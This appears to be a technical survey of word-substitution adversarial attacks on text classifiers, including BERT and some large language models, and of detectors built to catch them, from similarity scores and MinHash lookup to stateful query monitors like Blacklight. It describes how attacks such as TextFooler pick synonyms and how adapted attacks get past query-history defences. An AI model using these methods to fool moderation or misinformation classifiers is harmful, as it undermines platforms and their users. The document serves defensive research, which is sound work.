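# Detecting adversarial texts that differ from a clean original by only a few words: text-similarity methods and their limits

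## Adversarial texts that change only a few words, and how detectors are tested

An adversarial text is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a text classifier gives it the wrong label, although a human reader would still label it correctly. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of four topics for a news item. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one.

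Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, list content moderation and misinformation detection among the Web uses of such models, so some people have reasons to fool them. The motive can also be commercial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, explain that some services recommend products based on how a classifier rates past reviews. Anyone who can manipulate the classifier with doctored reviews can smear a competitor or promote poor products.

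### A film review with two words changed

Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, give an example of how few words an attack may need to change. The original text is a clearly negative review of the film *Caddyshack II*, about 118 words long, which opens by calling the film "NOTHING compared to the original". A convolutional neural network (CNN), a fairly simple network that responds to short runs of words, gives a probability of 0.87 that the review is negative.

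The attack changes only two words in the review. It replaces "script" with "hand" in a sentence about an actor who disliked the script, and further down it changes the first film's "so-called ace" to "so-called genius". It leaves an earlier "ace" unchanged. The CNN's probability for "negative" drops to 0.32, so it now classifies the review as "positive".

"Hand" is a synonym of "script" only where both mean handwriting, so the new sentence sounds odd, but hardly anyone would take the altered review for praise. Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran four other classifiers on it, and all four still labelled it negative, each with a probability of at least 0.67.

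The CNN here is the target classifier, the model the attacker wants to fool. The unaltered review is the original, and "script" and "hand" form a replacement pair. A clean text is any text that nobody has altered to fool a classifier, including the original and the thousands of reviews that no attacker has targeted.

### The two conditions

Researchers put the definition into symbols. Write *x* for the original, *x′* for the altered text and *f(x)* for the label that the target classifier gives to *x*. According to Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, *x′* is a valid adversarial text if

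*f(x′) ≠ f(x)* and *Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε*.

The classifier's answer must change, and the similarity between the two texts, *Sim*, must reach a set minimum, *ε*. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) write the first condition as requiring the answer on *x′* to differ from the correct label. The two versions agree whenever the classifier got the original right, and attacks normally start from such texts because there is no point in attacking a text that is already misclassified.

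Liu and colleagues (2026) still use the two conditions in this definition, but they set a maximum distance instead of a minimum similarity. Defenders use the same idea in reverse. *S-GBT* (2026) calls for a classifier whose output stays the same whichever words of a text an attacker swaps for synonyms.

Li and colleagues compute *Sim* with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns each text into a long list of numbers. They treat the two lists as vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point the same way. They require a value of at least 0.84. Like most versions of *Sim*, this one doesn't count shared words, so in principle a thorough paraphrase with hardly a word in common with the original could pass.

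A word-substitution attack leaves every word in place except the few it swaps, and each further swap risks pushing the text's similarity to the original below the minimum. Li and colleagues also cap the share of modified words, which they define as the number of positions at which the two texts differ, divided by the length of the text. For the *Caddyshack II* review, that share is 2 out of 118, or 1.7%. The cap is 10% for IMDB film reviews, which average 208 words, and 30% for the much shorter news items in the AG News collection. An altered film review that exceeds its cap counts as a failed attack, even if the classifier mislabels it.

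High overlap with the original is therefore part of what makes these texts adversarial. A defender can't expect more skilful attackers to leave less of it. If anything, they have an incentive to leave more, since *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-quality adversarial text as a fluent one with few changed words and a high similarity in meaning. Not every attack limits its changes, however. Li and colleagues introduced their cap because most existing attacks had none, and some would change every word of a sentence to get the intended answer.

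The two conditions use a minimum similarity instead of a human reader's judgment, and an edit can meet that minimum while changing what the text says.

### How an attack finds its words

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change characters (a typo in a telling word), words (a synonym) and whole sentences (a paraphrase). Wang and colleagues also count inserting a made-up sentence as a sentence-level attack. Zhu and colleagues consider word changes the main practical threat. Spell-checkers often catch typos, while rewritten sentences fool the classifier less often and tend to drift from the original's meaning. Word substitution leaves every word correctly spelled and nearly all of the original words in place.

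Most word-substitution attacks follow the same outline. A program ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence depends on them. It then goes down the ranking, tries near-synonyms for each word, and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct answer. It stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which is another reason so much of the original survives.

The share of words an attack changes depends on the length of the text. Jin and colleagues changed an average of 3.5% of the words in IMDB reviews when they attacked a CNN, and 6.1% when they attacked a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that most tests in this field still use. In one-sentence film reviews, they had to change between 14% and 17%. Those reviews average 20 words, so that is about three words, compared with roughly thirteen in an average IMDB review when the target was the BERT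 classifier.

Three attacks turn up in nearly every test of detectors, and they differ mainly in where they get their substitutes.

- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and swaps names for other names of the same type.
- TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, takes the nearest neighbours of a word among word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words and that its makers chose because synonyms lie close together in them.
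- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hides a word and has BERT fill the gap, and it can insert extra words too.

PWWS produced the altered *Caddyshack II* review. Many tests also include TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with a stricter similarity requirement.

The source of the substitute words matters to a detector because it affects how strange the result looks. In an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into the nonsensical "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Their own attack, BAE, when it only replaced words, produced the more plausible "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". They chose the example to show off BAE, but people also rated its replacements as more natural than TextFooler's. On one of their data sets, the originals scored 4.26 out of 5 for naturalness, BAE's replacements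 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17.

### How researchers test a detector

A detector decides whether a text is adversarial or clean. Most detectors compute a number for the text, called the detection score, and flag the text if the score passes a threshold.

To test a detector, researchers need a set of adversarial and clean texts, each labelled as one or the other. They take texts that the target classifier labels correctly, run an attack on each and keep the altered versions that fool it. The clean texts can be the originals of those same texts, as in Nguyen-Son and colleagues' work, or a separate batch of unaltered ones. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe both set-ups and provide a test collection covering four attacks, four data sets and four classifiers. Pairing each adversarial text with its original keeps a detector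 from scoring well merely by picking up on differences in topic or length, though the detector still receives each text on its own.

In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared seven detectors on the 2022 collection, again with BERT as the target classifier. Attack research has moved to newer targets faster. Guo and colleagues also attacked LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues attacked large language models and commercial services from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud.

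The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of texts the detector judges correctly. When half the texts are adversarial, guessing gives 50%. People did little better in a test by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, who shuffled 50 pairs and asked 11 raters whether each text was written by a human or generated by a machine. The raters were right 62.1% of the time.

But accuracy doesn't distinguish between missing an adversarial text and flagging a clean one. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more adversarial texts but also flags more clean ones. To compare detectors on equal terms, Yoo and colleagues set each threshold so that the false positive rate, the share of clean texts wrongly flagged, is 10%. They then report the true positive rate, the share of adversarial texts caught.

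Take their own detector on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. Its true positive rate was 96.6%. With 1,000 texts of each kind, that would mean 966 adversarial texts caught and 100 clean ones flagged by mistake. Of the 1,066 flagged texts, 90.6% really are adversarial, a share that goes by the name of precision. The F1 score combines precision *P* and the true positive rate *R* into one number, their harmonic mean:

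*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*.

Here it comes to 93.5%, exactly the figure that Yoo and colleagues report. (Their paper describes the true positive rate in words that actually fit precision, but the numbers only work out with the usual meaning.)

A weakness of F1 is that it depends on the ratio of adversarial to clean texts. Yoo and colleagues tested the same detector on reviews altered by TF-adj, and F1 was 95.0% when there were about as many adversarial texts as clean ones. In the paired set-up, there was only about one adversarial text for every nine clean ones, because TF-adj seldom succeeds. The detector still caught 98.8% of the adversarial texts, but F1 fell to 73.7% because false alarms made up a larger share of the texts it flagged.

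AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It does not depend on the mix of clean and adversarial texts or on the choice of a threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC barely changed between those two tests, from 0.987 to 0.986.

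But AUC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use, and it can rank detectors differently from the true positive rate. In Zhu and colleagues' results for AG News texts altered by TextFooler, a detector that scores how improbable the wording is according to GPT-2, an older language model, had an AUC of 0.886, while one based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.842. Yet at a 10% false positive rate, the frequency-based detector caught 82.4% of the adversarial texts and the GPT-2 one only 69.5%. These detection rates are more useful than AUC to anyone who has to run a detector at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

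### What a detector can use in place of the original

In all these tests, the researchers have the original because they made the adversarial text from it. A deployed detector usually has only the incoming text. It needs a clean counterpart to compare that text with, and there are five main candidates.

The most direct comparison is with a stored text. A website that keeps old reviews could search them for a near-duplicate of the new one, and it would find the *Caddyshack II* original if the reviewer had posted it there. A detector can also compare the input with ordinary English, using general word statistics such as how rare a word is or how poorly it fits its neighbours. A detector with access to the inside of the target classifier can use nearby training examples, as Yoo and colleagues do when they check whether the numbers the network computes for an input resemble those for its training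 texts. Zhu and colleagues compare the input with an altered copy of itself, masking the words that look most out of place and measuring how far the classifier's confidence shifts. Nguyen-Son and colleagues run the same input through other classifiers and look for a gap between their probabilities and the target's, like the one between the CNN's 0.32 for "negative" and the 0.67 or more from the other four.

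## Why high word overlap defeats a plain similarity score

The simplest comparison uses an incoming text's similarity to other texts as the detection score. Word substitution is hard to detect this way because an altered text keeps most of its words and so stays similar to its original, though how similar depends on the measure.

### Four measures of similarity

Take two short sentences, "the plot was thin" and "the story was thin". Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of items found in either:

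*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*.

If the items are words, the sentences share three ("the", "was" and "thin") out of five, which gives 0.6. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "thin was the plot" would score 1 against the first sentence.

Comparing n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive items, takes order into account. *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) defines the same ratio for sets of n-grams. The sentences share only one of their five distinct two-word sequences, "was thin", so the similarity drops to 0.2. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.4 for words and 0.8 for two-word sequences.

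Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words, here 1. Dividing it by the length gives the share of modified words, here 0.25. Li and colleagues cap this share. The measure only makes sense when the words line up, as they do when words are only substituted. A single inserted word shifts every word after it.

The fourth measure is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that come from a network such as the Universal Sentence Encoder. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, it is

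*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*,

where *u · v* is the sum of the products of matching entries and *|u|* is the length of the vector. Replacing "plot" with "story" should cost little here if the network has learned that the words mean similar things.

### What a few substitutions cost

A text of *L* words in which no n-gram repeats has *N = L − n + 1* different n-grams. A word in the middle of the text belongs to *n* of them, because it comes first in one, second in another, and so on. An attack that replaces the word removes those *n* n-grams and adds *n* new ones.

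Now let an attacker replace *k* words, far enough apart that no n-gram contains two of them and far enough from both ends that each belongs to *n* n-grams. The altered text loses *kn* of the original's n-grams and gains *kn* others, which we can assume do not occur elsewhere in the original. The two texts share *N − kn* n-grams and have *N + kn* between them, so

*J = (N − kn) / (N + kn)*.

With five substitutions in a text of 100 words, this gives:

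| Length of sequence (*n*) | Sequences in each text (*N*) | Shared | Found in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 105 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 98 | 83 | 113 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 96 | 71 | 121 | 0.587 |

As a rule of thumb, when texts are compared by *n*-word sequences, replacing 1% of the words lowers the similarity by about 2*n* percentage points, and by somewhat less as the changes add up. With two of its 118 or so words changed, the *Caddyshack II* review has a similarity to the original of about 0.97 for single words, 0.90 for three-word sequences and 0.84 for five-word sequences.

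The assumption that nothing repeats is reasonable for longer sequences but wrong for single words. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) treats documents as sets of word n-grams partly because the same n-gram rarely occurs twice in one of its documents. In contrast, the *Caddyshack II* attack left one "ace" in place, so the altered review's set of words still contains it. The spacing of the substitutions also matters. If the five substitutions in the 100-word text were next to each other, they would break only 7 three-word sequences instead of 15, raising the similarity from 0.735 to 0.867.

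Changing just a few words can lower a copy's similarity to the original below the threshold for near-duplicates. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, counts two documents as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity over three-word sequences is at least 0.80. Three isolated substitutions in a 100-word text reduce the similarity to 0.83, but a fourth reduces it to 0.78, so a filter with that threshold would accept the altered copy as a new text.

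### Overlap in real attacks

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues measured how much of a text TextFooler changes when it attacks BERT with a limit of 150 to 1,000 queries per text, depending on the data set. The last column of the table is an estimate from the formula above, which assumes isolated substitutions, so the real values are probably somewhat higher.

| Texts | Average length in words | Words changed | Cosine of sentence embeddings | Three-word Jaccard (estimate) |
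|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 5.4% | 0.968 | 0.72 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 8.3% | 0.938 | 0.60 |
| AG News items | 43 | 14.4% | 0.901 | 0.38 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 14.9% | 0.851 | 0.34 |

Embedding similarity barely changes when long reviews are attacked, while the three-word similarity of the short texts falls to just over a third. Even a third is high compared with unrelated texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap in two-word sequences, of only about 0.03 between human-written reviews of different scientific papers. Any of these measures would clearly link an altered text to its original, provided the detector had the original.

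An attacker can leave more words unchanged in a longer document. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) replaced an average of 4.8% of the words in news articles averaging 314 words. (Their text gives the average length as 1,972 words, but their table shows that this is the length in characters.) Character-by-character similarity between the altered articles and their originals ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the target classifier.

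Lin and colleagues attacked whole scientific papers. The modification rate was 0.076 for TextFooler and 0.136 for BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate substitutes. These rates count changed characters only in the sentences that the attack modified, so the share of the whole paper that changed is smaller.

BERTScore matches each word of one text with its closest counterpart in the other, using numbers that a language model computes for each word in context. The two attacks had reported scores of 0.989 and 0.983. These are less impressive than they look, because the human reviews of different papers already averaged 0.85. The altered sentences are still very close to their originals, but a score of 0.9 would mean little.

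Some newer attacks change even less. Against BERT, *PivotAttack* (2026) altered 1.0% of the words in Yelp reviews, 1.9% in texts from Yahoo and about 6% in one-sentence film reviews. But it had only 100 queries per text and succeeded on only 9.7% of the Yelp reviews, so the 1.0% figure may partly reflect which texts were easy to attack. Against Qwen2.5, a small language model used without extra training for the task, the attack changed 1.1% of the words in the Yahoo texts and succeeded 93.5% of the time, so the ease of attacking certain texts explains little of that low figure.

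Overlap isn't always this high. Guo and colleagues ran their own attack on Yelp reviews with only 200 queries per text. They changed 8.2% of the words to fool BERT but 22.3% to fool GPT-4o, and the cosine similarity in the GPT-4o test was just 0.773. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks from twelve methods. Some methods limit how many words may change, and others require similar embeddings. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, altered an average of 20% of the words in a text.

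For a 100-word text at that rate, the formula gives a similarity of 0.67 for single words and 0.24 for three-word sequences. If the changes fell on every fifth word, no five-word sequence would survive. A detector that relied on long sequences could then miss the connection between the two texts, even with the original on file.

### Similarity has no direction

Suppose the operator of a review site finds two reviews that are identical except for a few words, such as "script" in one where the other has "hand". Their high similarity is good evidence that one is an edited copy of the other, but not of which one is the copy.

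Swapping the two texts doesn't change their Jaccard similarity, because the shared items and the combined items stay the same. Hamming distance and cosine similarity are also symmetric. Any rule that judges a text only by its similarity to the other must therefore flag both the clean original and the adversarial text, or neither.

Some measures depend on the order in which the two texts are compared. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) check how far a paraphrase departs from its source by measuring the share of the source's three-word sequences that also appear in the paraphrase. Swapping the texts changes the result if one is much longer than the other, but substitution doesn't change the length. Under the formula's assumptions, both versions have *N* n-grams, with *N − kn* in common, so the share is *(N − kn)/N*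 in both directions.

The target classifier's labels don't show which version was altered either. The CNN labels one version of the *Caddyshack II* review negative and the other positive. If both are equally critical of the film, one label must be wrong, but the labels disagree whichever version is the original.

Other evidence is needed to tell which version was altered. The date could help, if the site stored one version years before the other arrived. The wording could also help, since "hand" sounds odd where "script" does not, as could the shift in the classifier's confidence when Zhu and colleagues mask such words. In the *Caddyshack II* case, the four other classifiers label both versions negative, which suggests that the version the CNN labelled positive is the altered one.

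### When the original is missing

The detector usually has only the incoming text and a reference collection of other clean texts, so the natural rule is to flag any text that is unusually far from everything in the collection. The small distance between an adversarial text and its original limits how well this rule can work.

Let *d* be the distance between two texts, and *s(x)* the distance from a text *x* to the nearest text in the collection. Let *x* be an original that is not in the collection, *x′* its altered version, and *δ* the distance between them.

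The argument needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Jaccard distance and the share of differing positions both obey it. Let *r* be the stored text nearest to *x*. The route from *x′* to *r* by way of *x* has length *δ + s(x)*, so the direct distance from *x′* to *r* is no greater than that. The stored text nearest to *x′* may be *r* or something closer still. Therefore

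*s(x′) ≤ d(x′, r) ≤ s(x) + δ*.

The detector flags a text when its score reaches a threshold *τ*. An adversarial text can reach *τ* only if its original already scored at least *τ − δ*. Suppose, further, that the scores of the attacked originals have the same distribution as those of other clean texts. The true positive rate is then at most *P(s(x) ≥ τ − δ)*, and the false positive rate is *P(s(x) ≥ τ)*. Subtracting one from the other gives

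*true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ P(τ − δ ≤ s(x) < τ)*.

Random flagging would flag adversarial and clean texts at the same rate. The detector can beat random flagging by at most the share of clean texts whose scores lie in a narrow band of width *δ* just below the threshold.

The gain can be small, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a text has 200 words and the attacker changes 5 of them. If the distance is the share of positions that differ, *δ* is 0.025. Suppose also that the scores of clean texts are spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.90. A band of width 0.025 then contains 0.025/0.30 of them, so the gain is at most about 8 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.87, the detector would have a false positive rate of 10% and catch at most 18% of the adversarial texts. Its AUC could not exceed 0.58.

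Flagging texts that lie unusually close to the collection doesn't help either. The triangle inequality also gives *s(x′) ≥ s(x) − δ*, so the same limit applies, with the band now just above the threshold. Using the average distance to all stored texts instead of the distance to the nearest one leaves the same limit, because the average can't change by more than *δ* either.

Comparing longer word sequences makes *δ* larger, but that alone doesn't make a good detector. The same five changes, if isolated, produce a three-word Jaccard distance of 0.14, which makes the limit on the gain much looser. But a text whose original is not in the collection will usually share few three-word sequences with anything there, and the attack can lower its similarity only by breaking those few. Suppose its similarity to the nearest stored text is 0.05 (again an invented figure). The attack breaks 15 of its 198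 three-word sequences, or 7.6%. If it breaks the shared ones in the same proportion, the similarity falls from 0.05 to about 0.046, which would be hard to tell from the ordinary variation between clean texts.

The assumption about the attacked originals holds exactly in a paired test, where the clean texts are the originals themselves. Outside such a test, attackers may succeed mostly on unusual texts, and a detector could then beat the limit by flagging unusual texts. But it would be identifying texts that are easy to attack, and would flag them just as readily if nobody had altered them.

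In 2021, Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested two older detectors, one based on word sequences and the other on the complexity of the text, on paired texts in which the attack never used the same replacement twice. The detectors' accuracy was between 51% and 57%, little better than guessing. (With equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, a gain of 8 points corresponds to an accuracy of 54%.) Both detectors learn from labelled examples instead of measuring a distance to the nearest stored text, so the limit does not strictly apply to them. But they still depend on the wording, which is nearly the same in both versions.

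Ertan and colleagues use closely related reasoning for the opposite purpose. They ask whether a score can show that a language model was trained on a copyrighted text, even if the developer paraphrased the text first. They call a score robust if paraphrasing changes it by less than some small amount, because the verdict then stays the same for every text whose score is at least that far from the threshold. A court would want that stability, but it is a problem when detecting adversarial texts, because the altered text will nearly always get the same verdict as the original.

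### Two ways out

The limit applies only when *δ* is small compared with the spread of the clean scores. One way to avoid it is therefore to measure distance in a space where changing a few words moves the text far.

General-purpose sentence embeddings are poorly suited to detecting these attacks, because attackers already use them to keep the altered text's embedding close to the original's. Asthana and colleagues list TextFooler and BAE among the attacks that require a high cosine similarity between the two embeddings. *PivotAttack* chooses whichever replacement for a word keeps the text's embedding closest to the original's. Still, the change in the embedding isn't always negligible. The angle between two embeddings, unlike one minus the cosine, obeys the triangle inequality, and the cosines in the table above correspond to angles of about 15 degrees for the IMDB reviews and 32 degrees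 for the one-sentence reviews. Whether those angles are large depends on how far apart clean texts normally are.

The target classifier is a better place to measure distance. An attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's answer, so a small edit must become a large shift somewhere between the input and the answer, as it did in the *Caddyshack II* example. Distances inside the classifier may reflect that shift. However, a large *δ* does not guarantee detection, because the altered text could move far and still land among clean texts with the other label.

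The other solution is to store the original. In the invented example, the altered text would then be 0.025 from a stored text, while an unrelated clean text would be at least 0.60 from any stored text. The limit no longer applies, because the originals now score zero and their scores are distributed very differently from those of other clean texts. A useful rule is to flag any text that is very close, but not identical, to a stored one. But the operator would still need a reason to trust the stored version over the new one, and the rule would also flag a review whose author had returned to correct a word.

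## Looking up the original among stored texts

Heavy overlap makes a plain similarity score ineffective, but it also makes the original easy to find if the operator has stored it. In *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) set aside attacks that change only words or characters. They argued that such edits leave the sentence structure intact, so the altered texts are easy to trace to their originals and filter out. They studied paraphrases instead, which they considered more dangerous. Two years later, however, Nguyen-Son and colleagues wrote that the heavy reuse of words confuses existing detectors and defences.

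Both statements can be true because they apply to different defenders. A defender who has the original can easily trace an altered text to it. The 2019 group did not explain where a defender would get the original, and they did not test the claim, since their adversarial texts were all paraphrases. The detectors they discussed in 2021 receive only the incoming text, so its overlap with the original does hide the change from those detectors.

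### The label-conflict rule

Suppose a review site has a collection of stored reviews whose labels it trusts because people assigned them. (The data that trained the classifier may be such a collection.) A detector could then handle each incoming text in four steps:

1. Find the most similar stored text.
2. Check that the two texts are nearly, but not exactly, identical.
3. Compare the stored text's trusted label with the classifier's answer for the incoming text.
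4. Flag the incoming text if the two labels differ.

In symbols, with *z* for the incoming text, *r* for the nearest stored text and *y(r)* for its trusted label, the rule flags *z* if

*J(z, r) ≥ τ*, *z ≠ r* and *f(z) ≠ y(r)*.

The second step excludes exact copies because mislabeling one is an ordinary classifier error. Comparing labels avoids flagging most honest revisions, because the classifier usually still labels them correctly.

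The rule would flag the altered *Caddyshack II* review because the stored original is labeled "negative" and the CNN labels the altered version "positive". The site could also correct the mistake by using the stored label.

The strongest argument for the rule is that an adversarial text, by definition, gets a wrong label from the target classifier. Once the search has found the original, the classifier's label must therefore conflict with the stored one, provided the stored label is right. The true positive rate is the share of attacked originals that are in the collection, multiplied by the share of those that the search finds. False alarms are also rare. A clean text with no near-duplicate on file can't trigger one, and a clean text that has a near-duplicate triggers one only if the classifier has mislabelled it, which the operator would want to know anyway, or if an honest edit has changed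 the right label.

The stored labels must not come from the target classifier. Similarity alone doesn't show which of two texts was altered, so the rule depends on the stored label being correct. Suppose the attacker posts the altered review first, and the site stores it with the CNN's label, "positive". When the clean original arrives, the CNN correctly labels it "negative", the two labels conflict, and the rule wrongly flags the original. If a person had labelled the stored version, its label would be "negative" and there would be no conflict.

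### Searching a large collection

Comparing an incoming text with every stored one gets slow as the collection grows. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, assumes a microsecond per comparison. At that speed, checking a new text takes a second against a million stored texts and almost three hours against ten billion.

The usual shortcut is to store a small summary of each text. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997) introduced the idea of treating a document as a set of n-grams, or "shingles", and showed that a few hundred bytes per document are enough to estimate how much two documents overlap.

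MinHash computes such a summary. The two sentences from the previous section, "the plot was thin" and "the story was thin", contain five different words between them. Suppose these words are put in random order. The MinHash value of each sentence is the first word in that order that occurs in it. If "was" comes first, both sentences get "was". If "story" comes first, the second sentence gets "story" and the first gets a different word. The values agree exactly when the first word in the order is one of the three shared words, which happens with probability 3/5. This probability is the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences, and the same reasoning works for any two sets.

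Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 values. The share of values on which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, typically to within about 0.05. In practice, systems replace each random order with a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a seemingly random number, and keep the lowest number.

Signatures make each comparison fast, but the detector would still have to compare an incoming text with every stored one. Leskovec (2025) explains in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large data sets, how to avoid this with a technique called banding. The system cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* values and files the text under each band in a separate index. It then compares an incoming text only with stored texts that match it exactly in at least one band.

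If the Jaccard similarity of two texts is *J*, all *r* values of a band agree with probability *J^r*. The chance that no band agrees is *(1 − J^r)^b*, so the chance that the search finds the pair is

*1 − (1 − J^r)^b*.

With 20 bands of 5 values, this probability is about 0.99 for a similarity of 0.735, which is the similarity based on three-word sequences after five isolated substitutions in 100 words. For a similarity of 0.1, it is about 0.0002. Even if every text in a collection of a million were that similar to the incoming one, the detector would have to compare only about 200 of them in full.

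These settings suit long reviews better than short texts. The table gives the formula's results for the three-word similarities estimated earlier from Guo and colleagues' TextFooler attacks on BERT, and for two similarity levels that unrelated texts might have.

| Pair of texts | Three-word Jaccard | Chance of a match, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of a match, 50 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB review and its altered version | 0.72 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
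| Yelp review and its altered version | 0.60 | 0.80 | over 0.999 |
| AG News item and its altered version | 0.38 | 0.15 | over 0.999 |
| One-sentence review and its altered version | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.998 |
| Unrelated texts, some shared phrases | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated texts, hardly any shared phrases | 0.01 | under 0.000001 | 0.005 |

With 20 bands of 5, the search would miss most altered news items and one-sentence reviews. Splitting the same 100 values into 50 bands of 2 finds nearly all of them but also returns many more unrelated texts. If a million stored texts each had a similarity of 0.01 to the incoming one, about 5,000 would need a full comparison, which would take about 5 milliseconds at a microsecond each. So an operator who has the original can find it, even for very short texts, by using looser settings than a near-duplicate filter needs.

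The rule works only if the collection contains the original. If an attacker writes a new review and alters it before posting, the original is never available to store, and a site that receives mostly new texts will seldom find a match. The rule is more useful for texts that people copy and repost, such as a hoax that fact-checkers have already labelled.

### Catching an attack by its queries

Even without the original, the operator may be able to compare a text with the attacker's earlier queries, which are nearly as useful. Most word-substitution attacks send the target classifier a series of trial versions, each differing from the last by a word or so. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) found in *Blacklight* that TextFooler needed an average of 669 queries to alter an IMDB review. If the operator stores those queries, almost every new one will have a near-duplicate on file.

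In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed this idea for images. Their detector stores each user's recent queries. It turns every image into 256 numbers with a neural network trained to keep slightly rotated or shifted versions of a picture close together. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same user and flags the query if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if the images arrived in random order. After a detection, the service can cancel the account.

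The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. One attack took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The other took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a method that needs 50 earlier queries to compare with. Both still succeeded every time, because the test let them continue after each detection. The defence made them expensive, since the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

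That protection depends on attacks needing many queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports that newer image attacks got past the same detector with as few as two or three accounts.

Blacklight, built by Li, Shan and colleagues, avoids the problem by keeping one history for all users and rejecting suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. They designed it for images but also adapted it to text. The text version replaces each word with its word vector, rounds the numbers, and slides a window along the result, hashing the contents at each position. It keeps a small selection of the hashes as the text's fingerprint and rejects a new query if more than half of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query. A replaced word changes only the windows that contain it, so most of the fingerprint survives a substitution,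 as most n-grams do.

On IMDB reviews, Blacklight detected every attack by TextFooler and two other methods, on average at the second query. It rejected at least 99.7% of the attack queries, and none of the attacks succeeded. Without Blacklight, TextFooler succeeded every time. The false positive rate was 0.49%.

That is far below the 10% at which Yoo and colleagues compare detectors, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. Blacklight uses the whole series of trial versions, while the detectors in Zhu and colleagues' March 2026 comparison get only the finished text. The collection behind that comparison could not be used to test Blacklight, because it contains finished adversarial texts but not the queries that led to them.

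The 2023 paper on stateful defences confirmed the result on 100 texts with BERT as the target classifier: Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%. However, an attack adapted to Blacklight still succeeded on 78% of the texts, changing an average of 20% of the words. That is twice the 10% cap that Li, Xu and colleagues set for IMDB reviews in 2021, so many of these altered texts might not count as valid adversarial texts under a strict definition. In that case, Blacklight would still have been of some use, because it would have forced the attacker to make cruder changes.

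Tests on text from after 2023 are hard to find. The newest work on query histories, from June 2026, still uses images.

### False alarms, privacy and attacks without queries

Honest users also send similar texts. Someone may submit three drafts of the same review, and a news agency may resend a story with one figure updated. The clean texts in *Blacklight*'s text test were probably separate IMDB reviews, so its false positive rate on text is weak evidence about such cases. In its image tests, which are more informative, the rate was 0.37% for a million photographs from a large general collection but 1.74% for video frames, even after Li, Shan and colleagues had removed identical frames.

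*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a query with individual earlier queries causes false alarms, because queries from honest users can be unexpectedly similar. Adjusting the threshold does not solve this. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the trade-off between detections and false alarms as fundamental and derive upper limits on the detection rate. In an image example from the other 2023 paper, making Blacklight more sensitive raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

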